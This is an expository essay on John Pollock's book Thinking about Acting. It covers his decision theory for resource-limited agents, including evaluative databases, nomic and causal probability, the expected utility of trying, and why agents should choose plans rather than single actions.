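# John Pollock's Thinking about Acting (2006): Decision Theory for Agents with Limited Powers

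## What question does the book ask, and where does its agent get its values?

*Thinking about Acting* (2006) is a book on rational decision making by the American philosopher John L. Pollock (1940–2009). It concerns how agents with limited memory, time and computing power should decide what to do. Most philosophical theories of decision start from an imagined agent without these limits. Pollock wanted a theory for real agents, primarily people but perhaps one day robots, and he framed the problem as what to do "given that I am who I am, with all my actual cognitive limitations". Part One covers where an agent's values come from, Part Two the kind of probability it needs, and Part Three how it should use both to choose.

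Pollock worked at the University of Arizona, mainly in epistemology, the theory of knowledge. He also tried to turn his theories into a working program called OSCAR, an architecture for a reasoning agent, which he wrote in the programming language LISP. According to the abstracts in his annotated list of *Publications*, OSCAR is based on the idea that an intelligent agent has to cope in a world where it does not know most of the facts. *Decision-Theoretic Planning in Autonomous Agents* gives the example of a rover exploring a largely unknown planet. Deduction alone would be of little use to the rover, since deduction yields only what the premises guarantee, and no camera image guarantees that the ground ahead will bear a wheel. The rover has to conclude that the ground is firm because it looks firm, drive on, and take the conclusion back if the wheels sink. In this kind of reasoning, called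 defeasible reasoning, the reasoner is justified in its conclusions for now and may withdraw them when new information or further thought counts against them.

OSCAR also explains why Pollock argues from the limits of physical devices to claims about rationality, which may look odd in a work of philosophy. In *Rational Cognition*, a book manuscript, he proposes to treat rationality as the solution to a design problem, and to ask how one would build an agent that can get about in the world. If no physical device could hold some body of data, that is a reason to deny that rational choice depends on holding it. The same manuscript separates thinking about what to believe from thinking about what to do. When two equally trustworthy people disagree about whether it is raining, it is sensible to suspend judgement. But a rational agent in the place of Buridan's ass, the animal of medieval legend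 that starved between two equally good bales of hay, would pick a bale at random.

### Classical decision theory and what it demands

Pollock's target is classical decision theory, his name for a family of theories that descend from Frank Ramsey, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, Leonard Savage and Richard Jeffrey. Pollock (2002), in *Rational Choice and Action Omnipotence*, states what they have in common. An agent faces a set of alternative actions. Each action may lead to various outcomes, and the list of outcomes covers every possibility without overlap. For each action A and outcome O the agent knows PROB(O/A), the probability of O if it does A, and it has a number U(O) for how good O would be. The expected value of the action is then the average value of its outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

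EV(A) = Σ U(O) · PROB(O/A)

One of Pollock's own examples is a choice between going to a film and staying home with a book. Suppose the film has a 60% chance of being good, worth 10, and a 40% chance of being dull, worth −2. Its expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−2) = 5.2. The book has a 90% chance of giving an evening worth 5 and a 10% chance of one worth 1, so its expected value is 4.6. Under the theory, the agent should choose the film, even though the book is the safer bet. Pollock calls this rule the optimality prescription. It states that rationality requires choosing an action only if no alternative has a higher expected value.

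The founders derived this rule from different starting points. Savage began with axioms about rational choice, von Neumann and Morgenstern with axioms about preferences between consequences, including lotteries, and Jeffrey with preferences between states of affairs. Some decision theorists have told Pollock that their theory is purely mathematical and therefore immune to philosophical objections. He accepts that reading, but points out that the mathematics alone then gives no guidance on how to choose.

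The calculation is easy when there are only two ways to spend an evening. It gets harder as the alternatives and outcomes multiply, until no agent with a finite memory can do it. Pollock distinguishes ideal rationality, which assumes unlimited powers, from real rationality, the rules of good thinking for agents with limited ones. According to the library catalogue's summary of the 2006 edition, he holds that theories of ideal rationality are largely irrelevant to the decisions of real agents. He assumes that a correct theory of how an agent should decide cannot require anything the agent is unable to do.

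That assumption is open to dispute. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* describes a parallel dispute about belief. Nobody can check all their beliefs for consistency, and some epistemologists infer that complete consistency is the wrong standard. Others think a standard can be correct even if no one meets it. Pollock's argument about values concerns what an agent could hold in memory at all, so it does not need the whole assumption.

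### Why the basic values cannot be a ranking

The formula takes the values U(O) as given. Pollock had worked out much of his account of where they come from in "Evaluative Cognition," a 2001 paper in *Noûs*. The paper starts from the fact that an agent uses values both to pick goals and to weigh plans. To pick a goal, the agent need only know that some state of affairs would be good. Weighing plans requires multiplying values by probabilities and adding up the products, and an ordinal measure, which only ranks outcomes, is not enough for that. The agent needs a cardinal measure, on which it makes sense to say that the step from C up to B is half as big as the step from B up to A.

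The usual view in economics, and among many philosophers, is that preferences are more basic than numerical values. People cannot find numbers for their values by looking inward, but they can say which of two things they prefer. Ramsey in the 1920s and Savage in the 1950s proved that if someone's preferences extend to certain wagers and obey some plausible axioms, they determine a cardinal measure of value, except for the choice of zero and unit. Pollock does not dispute the theorem, but he argues by counting that no agent could use a preference ranking as its basic record of what is good and bad.

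A world that 300 yes-or-no features describe completely has 2^300 possible states, or about 10^90, while the universe contains something like 10^78 elementary particles. An agent therefore cannot rank every state. Leaving out the features to which the agent is indifferent barely shortens the ranking, because an indifferent feature joined to one that matters gives a combination that matters. If toothache is bad, toothache on a Tuesday is bad too, and needs its own place in the ranking. A default rule works better. It treats toothache on a Tuesday exactly like toothache unless the ranking has a separate entry for it, so only combinations of the features that matter need a place.

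There are still too many combinations to rank. Pollock supposes that 30 features matter, each with two settings, which gives 60 simple conditions and 2^60 combinations of them. With 150 such features, which he thinks is a low figure for a human being, there are 2^300. His count is too high because it includes contradictory combinations, such as rain and no rain. The paper also gives 2^60 as roughly 8 × 10^19, when it is nearer 10^18. Correcting these errors does not make the ranking feasible. A consistent description can affirm, deny or omit each feature, so *n* features yield 3^n descriptions, which also grows exponentially.

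| Features that matter (*n*) | Consistent descriptions (3^n) | Pollock's count (2^2n) | Numbers to store if values add up (2*n*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27 | 64 | 6 |
| 10 | 59,049 | about 1 million | 20 |
| 30 | about 2 × 10^14 | about 10^18 | 60 |
| 150 | about 4 × 10^71 | about 2 × 10^90 | 300 |

Pollock cites the psychologist Thomas Landauer's estimate that human memory holds about 10^9 bits. Even on the lower count, 30 features require about 200,000 times that many entries.

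The right-hand column is Pollock's alternative. The agent stores a number for each setting of each feature, and presumes that a combination is worth the sum of its parts unless there is an entry to the contrary. For 150 features it needs about 300 entries, and Pollock calls this "the difference between the trivial and the impossible". This method doesn't work with a ranking, because ranks can't be added to find the value of a combination. For example, an agent might rank a concert above a swim and a swim above a nap. If the three are worth 10, 6 and 5, the swim and the nap together beat the concert by 11 to 10. If they are worth 10, 4 and 3, the concert wins by 10 to 7. The ranking is the same in both cases, so it doesn't determine whether the agent would prefer the concert or the pair.

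Pollock calls the store of basic values the evaluative database, and it contains only what the agent cannot work out from other entries. His example is a bowl of vanilla ice cream offered on the condition that the agent eats a dill pickle first. Suppose the ice cream is normally worth 6 and the pickle 0, but ice cream straight after a pickle is worth only 2. That pair gets its own entry, which overrides the sum. A warm evening worth 3 doesn't affect the value of either, so the agent adds it and gets 2 + 3 = 5. Where two entries overlap, the agent subtracts the value of the shared part to avoid counting it twice. If ice cream with a friend is worth 9, ice cream with a friend straight after a pickle is worth 2 + 9 − 6 = 5.

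Pollock uses defeasible reasoning about causes to defend the assumption that values add up. Features have value through the causal processes they start, which end in the agent liking or disliking its situation. An agent may presume that a process found in one situation will also occur in one with more features, until it learns that something interferes, as the pickle does. The scheme can still work if this presumption fails quite often. If every pair among 150 features interfered, in every combination of settings, the agent would need 44,700 further entries. Interference among all the triples would add about 4.4 million, still a manageable number. The number would become unmanageable only if values commonly depended on large combinations that no smaller ones helped to predict.

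### Could a short rule produce the ranking?

The argument so far counts only against an agent that stores its preference ranking as a list. An agent might instead be able to generate its preferences from a short rule, as a short rule gives the order of the whole numbers.

One such rule puts the features in order, say safety, then food, then comfort, and compares any two situations by the first feature on which they differ. A list of 150 features then gives a complete ranking of astronomically many combinations, so numbers are not the only compact way to represent a ranking. But the rule suits Pollock's purpose badly, because an agent that follows it will give up any amount of food for the slightest gain in safety. When outcomes are uncertain, it will refuse a feast that carries a one-in-a-billion extra risk. Assigning ordinary numbers to outcomes and comparing expected values cannot reproduce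 these choices.

A rule that gives each feature a weight and adds the weights allows trade-offs, but it is just an evaluative database. A case between storing values and storing preferences is more awkward for Pollock. An agent might store a comparison with a gamble for each feature, for example that a swim is exactly as good as a 40% chance of the best thing on the list. If it also presumes that values add up, about 300 such comparisons would give it everything the database gives. Pollock can correctly say that the 40% functions as a numerical value, but his opponent can reply that the agent is still storing a preference between two things. The size of the agent's memory does not settle this dispute.

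Armin Schulz reaches a similar verdict in *Preferences vs. Desires* (*Economics and Philosophy*, 2015), which lists Pollock's book among its references. He asks whether the states that move people to act are fundamentally attitudes to single things, like desires, or comparisons, like preferences. He concludes that neither computational efficiency nor the structure of rational choice theory can settle the question, but leans towards preferences because they make certain observed patterns in decision making easier to explain. His references include experiments on people who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. An agent that compares three fixed numbers cannot have such circular preferences, so a defender of the database has to say that the values shift with the context or that the reasoner makes a mistake. Pollock's argument still supports a narrower but substantial conclusion, that a real agent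 needs a compact basis for its evaluations, and that this basis must include information about how much better one thing is than another if the agent is to weigh chances.

People do not find numbers in their heads when they judge value, but Pollock replies that they do not find them for lengths either. Without a ruler, anyone can see that one line is much longer than another, or about twice as long, and people can sketch a figure whose area is roughly the average of three irregular shapes on a blackboard. They use what he calls analogue representations, mental magnitudes that behave like numbers, and fast special-purpose routines like those that let a fielder catch a ball without solving equations. He thinks people estimate expected values in this way too, by imagining how a plan might go and, in his phrase, mushing the possibilities together. This is an argument from analogy, and no experiment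 on value supports it, but it removes the objection that a cardinal measure would have to appear in the mind as a numeral.

### Where the numbers come from

A designer could enter the contents of the database by hand for a simple machine in a narrow setting, but not for an agent that must manage in the open world. To value democracy, or even a mother, the agent needs the concept, and it can hardly have the concept without knowing a good deal about the world, so the database has to grow as the agent learns. Yet Pollock thinks an agent can't work out what to value from facts alone, so the database needs another source of entries.

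Pollock argues that an agent's desires, though a natural candidate for the source of its values, do not settle what is good for it. He illustrates this with a woman who longs to travel abroad. She saves up, goes, and finds the flights tedious, the food horrible and the crowds of strangers frightening. If she still wanted to travel after that, most people would think her irrational. She might also keep travelling for years without noticing that she never enjoys it. Asked whether she likes foreign travel, she would say she does, and in one sense she would be right. She has what Pollock calls a feature liking, a favourable attitude to a kind of situation, which she can hold without being in it. But a feature liking works rather like a prediction, and hers is wrong because she doesn't enjoy travelling when she does it.

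It is wrong about her state liking, which is how much she likes the situation she is in at the time. (The book uses "state liking" for what the 2001 paper calls "situation-liking".) State liking is a feeling that varies in degree through the day and does not need an object. A patient's state liking falls in the dentist's chair and recovers afterwards, though her opinion of the world as a whole may not have changed. Pollock treats state liking as the final authority, which overrides desires and feature likings that conflict with it.

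The database contains feature likings, which the agent corrects through experience of state liking. In the book, Pollock calls this learning evaluative induction. Since state liking is a feeling at a moment, he treats it as the rate at which value accrues, and the value of an episode is the total over time. Suppose ten hours of flying lower the traveller's liking by 2 units relative to what it would otherwise have been, and three hours in a museum raise it by 4. The trip's value is −20 + 12 = −8. If two further trips have values of +4 and −11, the average is −5, which she should enter for foreign travel. Only the change caused by travelling counts, so a trip's value excludes any good spirits she would have had at home.

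Hunger, pain and fatigue affect state liking before an agent has any beliefs. Pollock supposes that conditioning then spreads this effect to beliefs, one link at a time, until a person can feel better or worse about the fate of a democracy. He admits that the mechanism is crude and that whether it can produce the more complex social feelings is an open question. He adopts it because he sees no other way to attach value to concepts that an agent has to learn.

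Pollock acknowledges that this view resembles Jeremy Bentham's doctrine that happiness is the only thing good in itself. He claims less than Bentham, since he is describing how evaluation works and takes no stand on what is really valuable. But his view still faces an objection from Robert Nozick, who imagined an experience machine that could make life seem any way its user chose. A physicist who plugs in may be delighted because he falsely believes he has found a unified field theory. Pollock agrees that this gives the physicist no reason to plug in, so he revises his account to consider how much the agent would like its situation if it had true beliefs about everything relevant. This gives the right answer for a physicist who would be appalled to learn the truth, but a different answer for one who would stay contented. Readers who think the contented physicist is missing something too will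 find the revision insufficient.

A related complaint is that such an agent is selfish. In *Pollock on Practical Reasoning*, Hitchcock judges OSCAR's model of practical reasoning better than rival models built from beliefs, desires and intentions, but finds it egoistic and unsocial. This criticism is right about the source of the agent's values, since the agent consults only its own feelings and the total runs only to the end of its own life. It applies less well to the content of those values, because a parent's state liking depends heavily on how the children are doing and what is likely to become of them, and Pollock allows for built-in responses to moral matters, property and revenge. Pollock leaves open how to build morality into an agent so that it affects what the agent does, a question he calls very interesting.

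## How does the book evaluate a single action?

To evaluate an action, an agent needs probabilities as well as values. Many decision theorists use subjective probabilities, which measure how strongly the agent believes something. Pollock argues that subjective probability makes no sense for realistic agents and replaces it with an objective kind. He then changes the formula for expected value in two more ways, so that the agent counts only what its action would bring about and allows for the chance that it will be unable to perform it.

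### Why not use degrees of belief?

Part of Pollock's case is a counting argument like the one against preference rankings. *The Need for an Epistemology* points out that designers of planning programs usually assume a complete probability distribution, which assigns a probability to every combination of the relevant facts. For 300 yes-or-no facts, that means 2^300 probabilities, and a rover on Mars will have to deal with more than 300 facts. The standard remedy is a Bayesian network, a diagram that records only the direct dependencies between facts. Pollock replies that even if the network needed only one in every trillion of the probabilities, it would still need about 10^78.

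Pollock illustrates this with a table holding 300 numbered blocks, half of them greasy. Pushing a block's button costs $2 and makes a robot arm try to lift the block off the table, which earns $100 if it succeeds. The arm always lifts a dry block but lifts a greasy one only one time in ten. The agent has 300 turns, and between turns it may pay $1 to look at the table. Everyone he asked saw at once that the best plan is to push each button once and never look. The first push of a button gains 0.55 × 100 − 2 = $53 on average. A block that stays put after a push must be greasy, so a second push gains only $8 on average.

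A Bayesian network of manageable size can represent this problem, although Pollock claims that none can. Grease makes a block stay, and a block that stays is a sign of grease. Pollock thinks the network would therefore need arrows in both directions, but a single arrow from cause to effect allows inference both ways. The condition that half the blocks are greasy needs only a running count of the greasy ones, which adds one node per block. So a compact description can replace an astronomically large table here, as a short rule could replace a list of preferences. The part of his argument that still holds is that the rover would have to discover such a description for itself, since it does not know in advance which facts matter.

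Pollock also objects that subjective probabilities are too loosely constrained. If they only have to obey the rules of probability, an agent can assign any probability to the ground ahead being firm, as long as it adjusts its other probabilities to fit. He admits that this dismissal is quick, and many Bayesians do require more, for instance that degrees of belief match known frequencies.

The book's other target is Bayesian epistemology, which uses the rules of probability to measure how well justified a belief is. The rules give every logical truth a probability of 1, yet people are often unjustified in believing a logical truth that nobody has proved to them. Fitelson (2009), in *Pollock on probability in epistemology*, replies that a Bayesian can model an agent who is unsure of most logical truths by applying the rules to a simple language that cannot express those truths as such. He concedes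 that the agent would still have to be certain of every tautology in that language. Pollock also objects that a conclusion can be less probable than each of its premises, since two premises with a probability of 0.95 each guarantee a probability of only 0.90 for their conclusion. Fitelson replies that the loss is small when the premises are few and highly probable, because a conclusion's uncertainty cannot exceed the sum of the premises' uncertainties. However, this limit still allows a conclusion drawn from 100 premises with a probability of 0.99 each to have a probability of 0.

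### Nomic probability and direct inference

Pollock's replacement is nomic probability, from the Greek word for law. The nomic probability of an F among Gs is, roughly, the proportion of physically possible Gs that would be F. A frequency covers only actual cases. An unbuilt bridge has no record of collapses, but the laws of nature may still make it likely to fall. Frequencies are evidence for nomic probabilities. If the rover finds that 70 out of 100 patches of dark sand are soft, it may defeasibly infer that the nomic probability of dark sand being soft is about 0.7.

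Fitelson doubts that such proportions among possible cases exist, or that anyone could know them. A reviewer of *Causal Probability*, the 2002 paper in which Pollock built on this theory, finds his system coherent. But the reviewer expects many readers to resist its reliance on projectibility, the idea that only some properties support generalisation from a sample.

A nomic probability is about sand in general, but the rover needs a probability for the patch in front of its wheels. Pollock writes prob for the general kind and PROB for the probability of a particular proposition, and he calls inferring the second from the first direct inference. If the rover knows that a patch is G and that prob(F/G) = r, it has a defeasible reason to conclude that the probability of this patch being F is r. It loses that reason if it learns that the patch is also H and that prob(F/G&H) differs from r. In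 Pollock's example, sand of a certain reddish colour has a 0.95 probability of being soft, so the rover infers 0.95 for the patch ahead. It then notices the patch's texture, and sand with both that colour and that texture has only a 0.6 probability of being soft. The rover therefore replaces 0.95 with 0.6, which is based on more information.

Often the rover will have a figure for the colour and another for the texture, but none for the two together. The rules of probability then allow any answer from 0 to 1. In *Probable Probabilities*, Pollock argues that an agent may defeasibly assume independence when it has no information to the contrary. He also gives a function for combining the two figures, r and s, with the general rate a:

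Y(r, s : a) = rs(1 − a) / [rs + a(1 − r − s)]

If 50% of all sand, 80% of red sand and 70% of coarse sand is soft, the estimated proportion of coarse red sand that is soft is 0.28/0.31, or about 0.90.

Fitelson's sharpest objection concerns a companion rule, the statistical syllogism, which takes an agent from a high probability to a plain belief. One man in 10,000 of Jim's age has a rare disease, and the test for it errs once in 1,000 times, for both the sick and the healthy. Jim tests positive. Because the disease is so rare, false positives outnumber true ones ten to one, so Jim is still about 91% likely to be healthy. Under Pollock's rule, the positive result is a strong reason to believe that Jim is healthy, even though it lowered the probability from 99.99%. This is an oddity in Pollock's theory of belief, but it barely affects his theory of action. A doctor deciding whether to treat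 Jim would weigh the outcomes by 0.91 and 0.09, which requires only direct inference.

Pollock's view is closer to subjective probability than his rhetoric suggests. An agent that believes the nomic probability of red sand being soft is 0.95 will treat a randomly chosen red patch as 95% likely to be soft, which looks just like a degree of belief. The probability he favours for decisions is the objective probability of a proposition given everything the agent justifiably believes, so agents with different evidence will use different numbers. But unlike a merely coherent degree of belief, the agent's belief about sand can be false, in the same way as a belief about the weight of a rock. Pollock's agent may also have no probability for a proposition until it has evidence, while a Bayesian agent is supposed to have one for every proposition.

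### Causes and symptoms

Even an objective probability can mislead an agent, because an action may be a sign of an outcome without causing it. *The Logical Foundations of Decision-Theoretic Planning in Autonomous Agents* (Pollock, 2003) takes an example from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker in which smoking is pleasant and harmless, but a gene both makes people want to smoke and predisposes them to cancer. Suppose that 20% of people have the gene, including 60% of smokers and 10% of abstainers. The chance of cancer is 50% with the gene and 1% without it. Smoking is worth +10 and cancer −1,000.

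With ordinary conditional probabilities, a smoker's chance of cancer is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.304, and an abstainer's is 0.059. The expected values are −294 and −59, so by this calculation the agent should abstain. But abstaining doesn't protect anyone, because it doesn't change whether they have the gene.

Pollock's remedy is to compute forward in time. The agent considers the background states B that may have held before the action, gives each the probability it had before the action, and asks how likely the outcome O would be if the agent did A in that state:

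C-PROB_A(O) = Σ PROB(B) · PROB(O/A&B)

Ordinary conditional probability would use PROB(B/A) instead of PROB(B), and so would treat the choice as evidence about the past. In the smoking case, the backgrounds are having the gene and lacking it. The causal probability of cancer is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.108 for both actions, so smoking has the higher expected value, by exactly the value of its pleasure.

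| Action | Ordinary probability of cancer | Expected value | Causal probability of cancer | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoke | 0.304 | −294 | 0.108 | −98 |
| Abstain | 0.059 | −59 | 0.108 | −108 |

Strictly, a background state is a complete description of the world up to the action, which no agent could write down. Pollock proves that the agent can leave out anything that makes no difference to the outcome. For example, the genes of the smoker's parents make no further difference once the description includes the smoker's own genes. A childhood on a nuclear waste dump does affect the risk of cancer, but the agent can still omit it from the sum if smoking is not a sign of such a childhood among people with the gene or among people without it. When an action is not a sign of any background state, its causal and ordinary probabilities are equal.

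The formula has the same form as one that the philosopher Brian Skyrms developed in the early 1980s, but Pollock uses objective rather than subjective probabilities. Skyrms also took causal dependence as given, whereas Pollock uses only dates and assigns to the background whatever was already the case when the agent acted. He therefore doesn't have to explain causation first, but he has to assume that no action can influence anything earlier. Actions that take time are also harder to handle, because a habit such as smoking can overlap with its own effects.

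Defenders of ordinary conditional probability answer the smoking case with the tickle defence. They say the gene makes people want to smoke, so an agent who notices the desire already has evidence that she carries the gene. If the desire makes the gene 60% likely whether or not she then smokes, ordinary probabilities give expected values of −294 for smoking and −304 for abstaining, so she should smoke. This defence works only if she can detect the desire and the gene has no other influence on her choice. Pollock's formula gives the right result without either condition.

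Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969, divides people more evenly. An agent can take either a closed box alone or both it and an open box containing $1,000. A predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. If the predictor is right 90% of the time, the expected value calculated with ordinary probabilities is $900,000 for taking one box and $101,000 for taking both. Causal probability treats the contents of the closed box as part of the background, so taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more, however likely the million is to be there.

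In 2003 Pollock held that intuitions about Newcomb's problem conflict, so he based his case on the smoking example instead. In *A Resource-Bounded Agent Addresses the Newcomb Problem* (2010), he argues that the standard arguments on both sides are incomplete and that attempts to complete them rely on mistaken principles of choice. He thinks a fuller argument, which considers how the predictor makes its prediction, supports a form of causal decision theory. For example, if the predictor relied on a brain scan from the day before, both the scan and the money would predate the choice. People who favour taking one box will still point out that agents who reason this way usually get only $1,000.

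### When an agent cannot act, or cannot even try

In the earlier choice between a film and a book, the film had an expected value of 5.2 and the book 4.6. Pollock adds that the agent can get to the cinema only by bus, and that there is a 50% chance of a bus strike. The film's expected value remains 5.2, because it is an average over what happens if the agent goes. Classical decision theory thus assumes that an agent can perform any action it chooses, which Pollock calls action omnipotence.

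Practical decision analysts would rewrite the problem as a choice between trying to go and staying at home. Pollock tests this idea with an example in which someone offers an agent $10 to wiggle its left index finger in ten minutes' time, or $100 to wiggle the right one, which is paralysed and may not recover by then. Under the classical formula, the agent should choose the right finger, however unlikely the finger is to recover. If the options are instead to try to wiggle one finger or the other, trying the right one is worth $100 times the chance of success, so the agent should choose it only if that chance is above 10%.

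This is the correct answer, but Pollock denies that an agent can always try. Suppose he shows someone a wooden block, burns it in an incinerator, and then asks her to paint it red. Nothing she could do would count as trying. Her belief that the block has burned stops her, rather than the fire itself, since she would be equally unable to try if he had only tricked her into believing it. If the block had burned but she thought it was sitting in front of paint sprayers, she could try to paint it by switching them on. In Pollock's view, trying to do something like this means trying to carry out a plan for doing it. A person may therefore also be unable to try because she has no plan or no paint, or does not know which block to paint.

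The block is a disputable example, because people do seem to try things they believe to be impossible. A patient who is sure that her hand is paralysed can still try to move it when her doctor asks. Pollock is unsure whether someone could try to wiggle a finger they know they have lost. His argument from timing is stronger. An agent always decides before it acts, sometimes years before, and in the meantime it may fall asleep or lose the paint. Even on a broad view of what counts as trying, the agent cannot be certain when it decides that it will be able to try later.

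### Deriving expected utility

Since any kind of action can fail, Pollock has the agent evaluate an action by the expected value of trying it, EV(try-A), discounted by the probability that the agent will be able to try. Multiplying the action's own expected value by its chance of success would ignore the downsides of a failed attempt. Suppose that moving a boulder is worth 50, the effort is worth −15 and the chance of success is 20%. Multiplying gives 0.2 × (50 − 15) = 7, but the agent spends the effort whether or not the boulder moves, so the attempt is worth 0.2 × 50 − 15 = −5.

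Discounting an action's total value by the chance of being able to try it still gives a wrong answer when the agent would get some of that value anyway. In Pollock's example, the agent gets $10 whatever it does. Action A would certainly bring another $10 if the agent tried it, but there is only a 50% chance that the agent will be able to try. Action B would bring another $1 for certain. The discounted totals are 0.5 × 20 = 10 for A and 11 for B, which favours B. But a 50% chance of an extra $10 is plainly better than a certain extra $1. The agent should discount only the gain over doing nothing, which gives 0.5 × 10 = 5 for A and 1 for B. In classical decision theory, adding the same amount to every outcome never changes the choice, but it does here because the agent multiplies the totals by different chances of being able to try.

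Pollock writes "nil" for doing none of the alternatives. If "can" is short for the agent's being able to try A, his definition of the action's expected utility (EU) comes to this:

EU(A) = PROB(can) · [EV(try-A/can) − EV(nil/can)]

Both values inside the brackets assume that the agent can try. To see why the second one must, suppose someone has a one-in-a-million chance of winning a $20 bill and is considering whether to turn the bill round once in her hand. She can try this only if she has won, so trying has an expected value of $20. Doing nothing has an expected value close to zero, because she has probably lost, so turning the bill seems to add $20. But if the value of doing nothing is also calculated on the assumption that she can try, she has the bill either way, and turning it adds nothing.

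The first condition matters because being able to try can be evidence about the past. Pollock considers a war game in which the enemy may destroy a plane before its owner can use it. Suppose there is a 40% chance that earlier raids have crippled the enemy's air force. The plane has a 90% chance of surviving if the raids worked and a 30% chance if they did not, or 54% overall. An attack would succeed 80% of the time against a crippled air force and 20% of the time otherwise. Before anyone knows whether the plane has survived, the causal probability of success is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.44. Given that the plane has survived, the raids probably worked, and the probability rises to 0.60. The plan's chance of success is therefore 0.54 × 0.60, or about 32%. Without the condition, the planner would calculate 0.54 × 0.44, or about 24%, and might wrongly prefer some other attack with a 30% chance.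 Pollock's 2002 version of the formula lacked this condition. The condition makes no difference with ordinary probabilities, since nobody tries without being able to, but it does with causal ones.

The result looks like a patchwork of fixes, but Pollock proves that it is equivalent to something simple. Consider the policy of trying A if you can and otherwise doing nothing. Its expected value is

PROB(can) · EV(try-A/can) + PROB(cannot) · EV(nil/cannot)

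The expected value of doing nothing in either case is

PROB(can) · EV(nil/can) + PROB(cannot) · EV(nil/cannot)

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves the expected utility of A. In the money example, the policy for A is worth 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 10 = 15, the policy for B is worth 11, and doing nothing is worth 10. Pollock concludes that choosing an action amounts to adopting a policy of this kind.

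The policy does not include a second choice. If an empty evening is worth 0 and the buses may be on strike, trying for the film is worth 2.6, less than the 4.6 for reading the book. But an agent that goes to the film if the bus comes and reads the book if it doesn't can expect 0.5 × 5.2 + 0.5 × 4.6 = 4.9. Pollock mentions that conditional policies can have a second branch like this, but his definition of expected utility for a single action does not include one.

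### Could the options be decisions?

Another way to deal with the failure of action omnipotence is to keep the classical formula and say that an agent really chooses between decisions. Whether the finger moves is then one more uncertain outcome of deciding to move it. The two methods often agree. If deciding has no effects of its own and the agent always follows through when it can, then deciding on A has the same expected value as the policy of trying A if possible.

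Pollock rejects treating options as decisions, partly because decisions can have irrelevant effects. In his example, his decision to run for Congress might anger his wife, though she might get excited about the campaign once it began. He thinks her anger at the decision has no bearing on whether he should run. The obvious response is that her anger is a real drawback, and that someone who ignores it will be worse off. Mullen (2018) raises a different difficulty. If options are decisions, rational deliberation seems to involve decision instability, in which leaning towards one option makes another look better.

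Pollock also reports a doubt about whether an addicted smoker can literally decide to stop. The doubt also affects his own theory, because such a smoker may be just as unable to adopt the policy of trying to stop if he can. Pollock could answer that adopting the best policy is how deliberation ends, not a further action the agent has to evaluate, but someone who treats options as decisions could say the same about deciding.

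The hardest case for Pollock is an example he uses against his opponents. He decides to go to the grocery store but keeps getting distracted and never goes, although he could have gone at any time that afternoon. He says that his tendency to get distracted lowers the value of deciding to go but is irrelevant to whether he should go. This is awkward for a theory of what to do given one's actual cognitive limitations, because distractibility is one of them. An agent that knows it abandons nine diets out of ten has a good reason not to spend $200 on diet food, but Pollock's formula leaves out that reason if the agent could have kept to the diet.

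## Why choose plans, and why not the best plan?

The expected utility of an action often depends on what else the agent is going to do. Pollock concludes that agents should choose whole plans, and choose actions only as parts of them. He also argues that it is a mistake to look for the plan with the highest expected utility.

### Why single actions are not enough

Pollock's main example is an agent that has to move a ton of gold and a ton of silver with a one-ton truck. Both loads would fit in the truck together, but the weight might damage the springs. Suppose that delivering either metal is worth 50, each trip costs 5, and carrying both at once causes expected damage of 20. A trip with either metal alone is then worth 45, and a joint trip is worth 100 − 5 − 20 = 75. An agent that compares only these three actions will overload the truck, although two separate trips would be worth 90.

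A classical decision theorist could reply that the value of the gold trip should include the value of whatever the agent will do afterwards. If the agent will come back for the silver with probability p, setting out with the gold is worth 45 + 45p, which is more than 75 when p is above two-thirds. This gives the right answer only if the agent already has a view about whether it will make the second trip, and that depends on what it plans to do. Pollock accepts that his example may show that an action in isolation has no definite expected value.

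Actions can also interfere with each other. In *Against Optimality*, Pollock describes a delivery robot with a low battery that has to decide when and where to recharge. If it considers only when, it should clearly recharge before delivering its package. But if it chooses a cheap charging station on the far side of town, and has other errands there, it may do better to deliver the package first.

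Pollock expects AI planning specialists to answer "Of course. So what?", since their programs already evaluate plans. He argues that they cannot use classical decision theory to justify evaluating plans, because under that theory an agent chooses actions one at a time, and a good plan may contain actions that no agent would choose individually.

Pollock defines the expected utility of a plan, like that of an action, as the gain from trying to carry it out if the agent can. Trying to carry out a plan does not require trying every step. Someone who puts the kettle on and then finds no tea in the cupboard has still tried to make tea. In simple cases, a plan's expected utility is the sum of what each step is expected to add after the earlier ones. If heating the water has a utility of −1, the chance of finding a tea bag is 90% and the tea has a utility of 10, the plan's expected utility is −1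 + 0.9 × 10 = 8. If a plan leaves the order of its steps open, like a plan for putting on two socks and two shoes, he gives it the lowest expected utility it would have under any order it allows.

### Why a bigger plan can always win

The rule "adopt the plan with the highest expected utility" requires an account of which plans are rivals. Two plans are clearly rivals if the agent cannot carry out both, but they can also be rivals if it can. Pollock imagines an office robot with orders to take a copy of a document to either of two offices. It could visit both, but it has no reason to. If delivery is worth 12, and the journey reduces that value by 2 for office 1 and by 4 for office 2, the plans are worth 10 and 8 separately but only 6 together. Pollock therefore counts plans as rivals if carrying out both would be worth less than carrying out one of them.

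Rivalry of this kind does not divide plans into separate sets of alternatives. Suppose someone planning a wedding wants exactly one borrowed thing and exactly one blue thing. A borrowed necklace is then a rival to a borrowed blue scarf, and the scarf is a rival to a blue ribbon, but the necklace and the ribbon are not rivals. So Pollock considers a rule that does not require such sets, under which an agent may adopt a plan only if no rival has a higher expected utility.

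The trouble is that a rival can grow. Suppose the robot can also recharge its battery, which is worth 5.

| Plan | Expected utility | A rival worth more |
|---|---|---|
| Office 2 | 8 | Office 1 |
| Office 1 | 10 | Office 2, then recharge |
| Office 2, then recharge | 13 | Office 1, then recharge |
| Office 1, then recharge | 15 | Office 2, then recharge, then any task worth more than 2 |

The robot can extend the table as long as it can think of worthwhile things to do, so the rule would forbid it from adopting any plan.

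Pollock rejects disqualifying plans that add an unrelated goal, because the two-trip plan also joins two unrelated goals, and disqualifying it would bring back the wrong answer about the truck. His reply is too hasty, because an agent could compare only plans with the same goals. The joint trip and the two separate trips are both meant to deliver the gold and the silver, so the agent could compare them and choose the two trips. Office 2 with recharging has a goal that the office 1 plan lacks, so it would not count as a rival to it.

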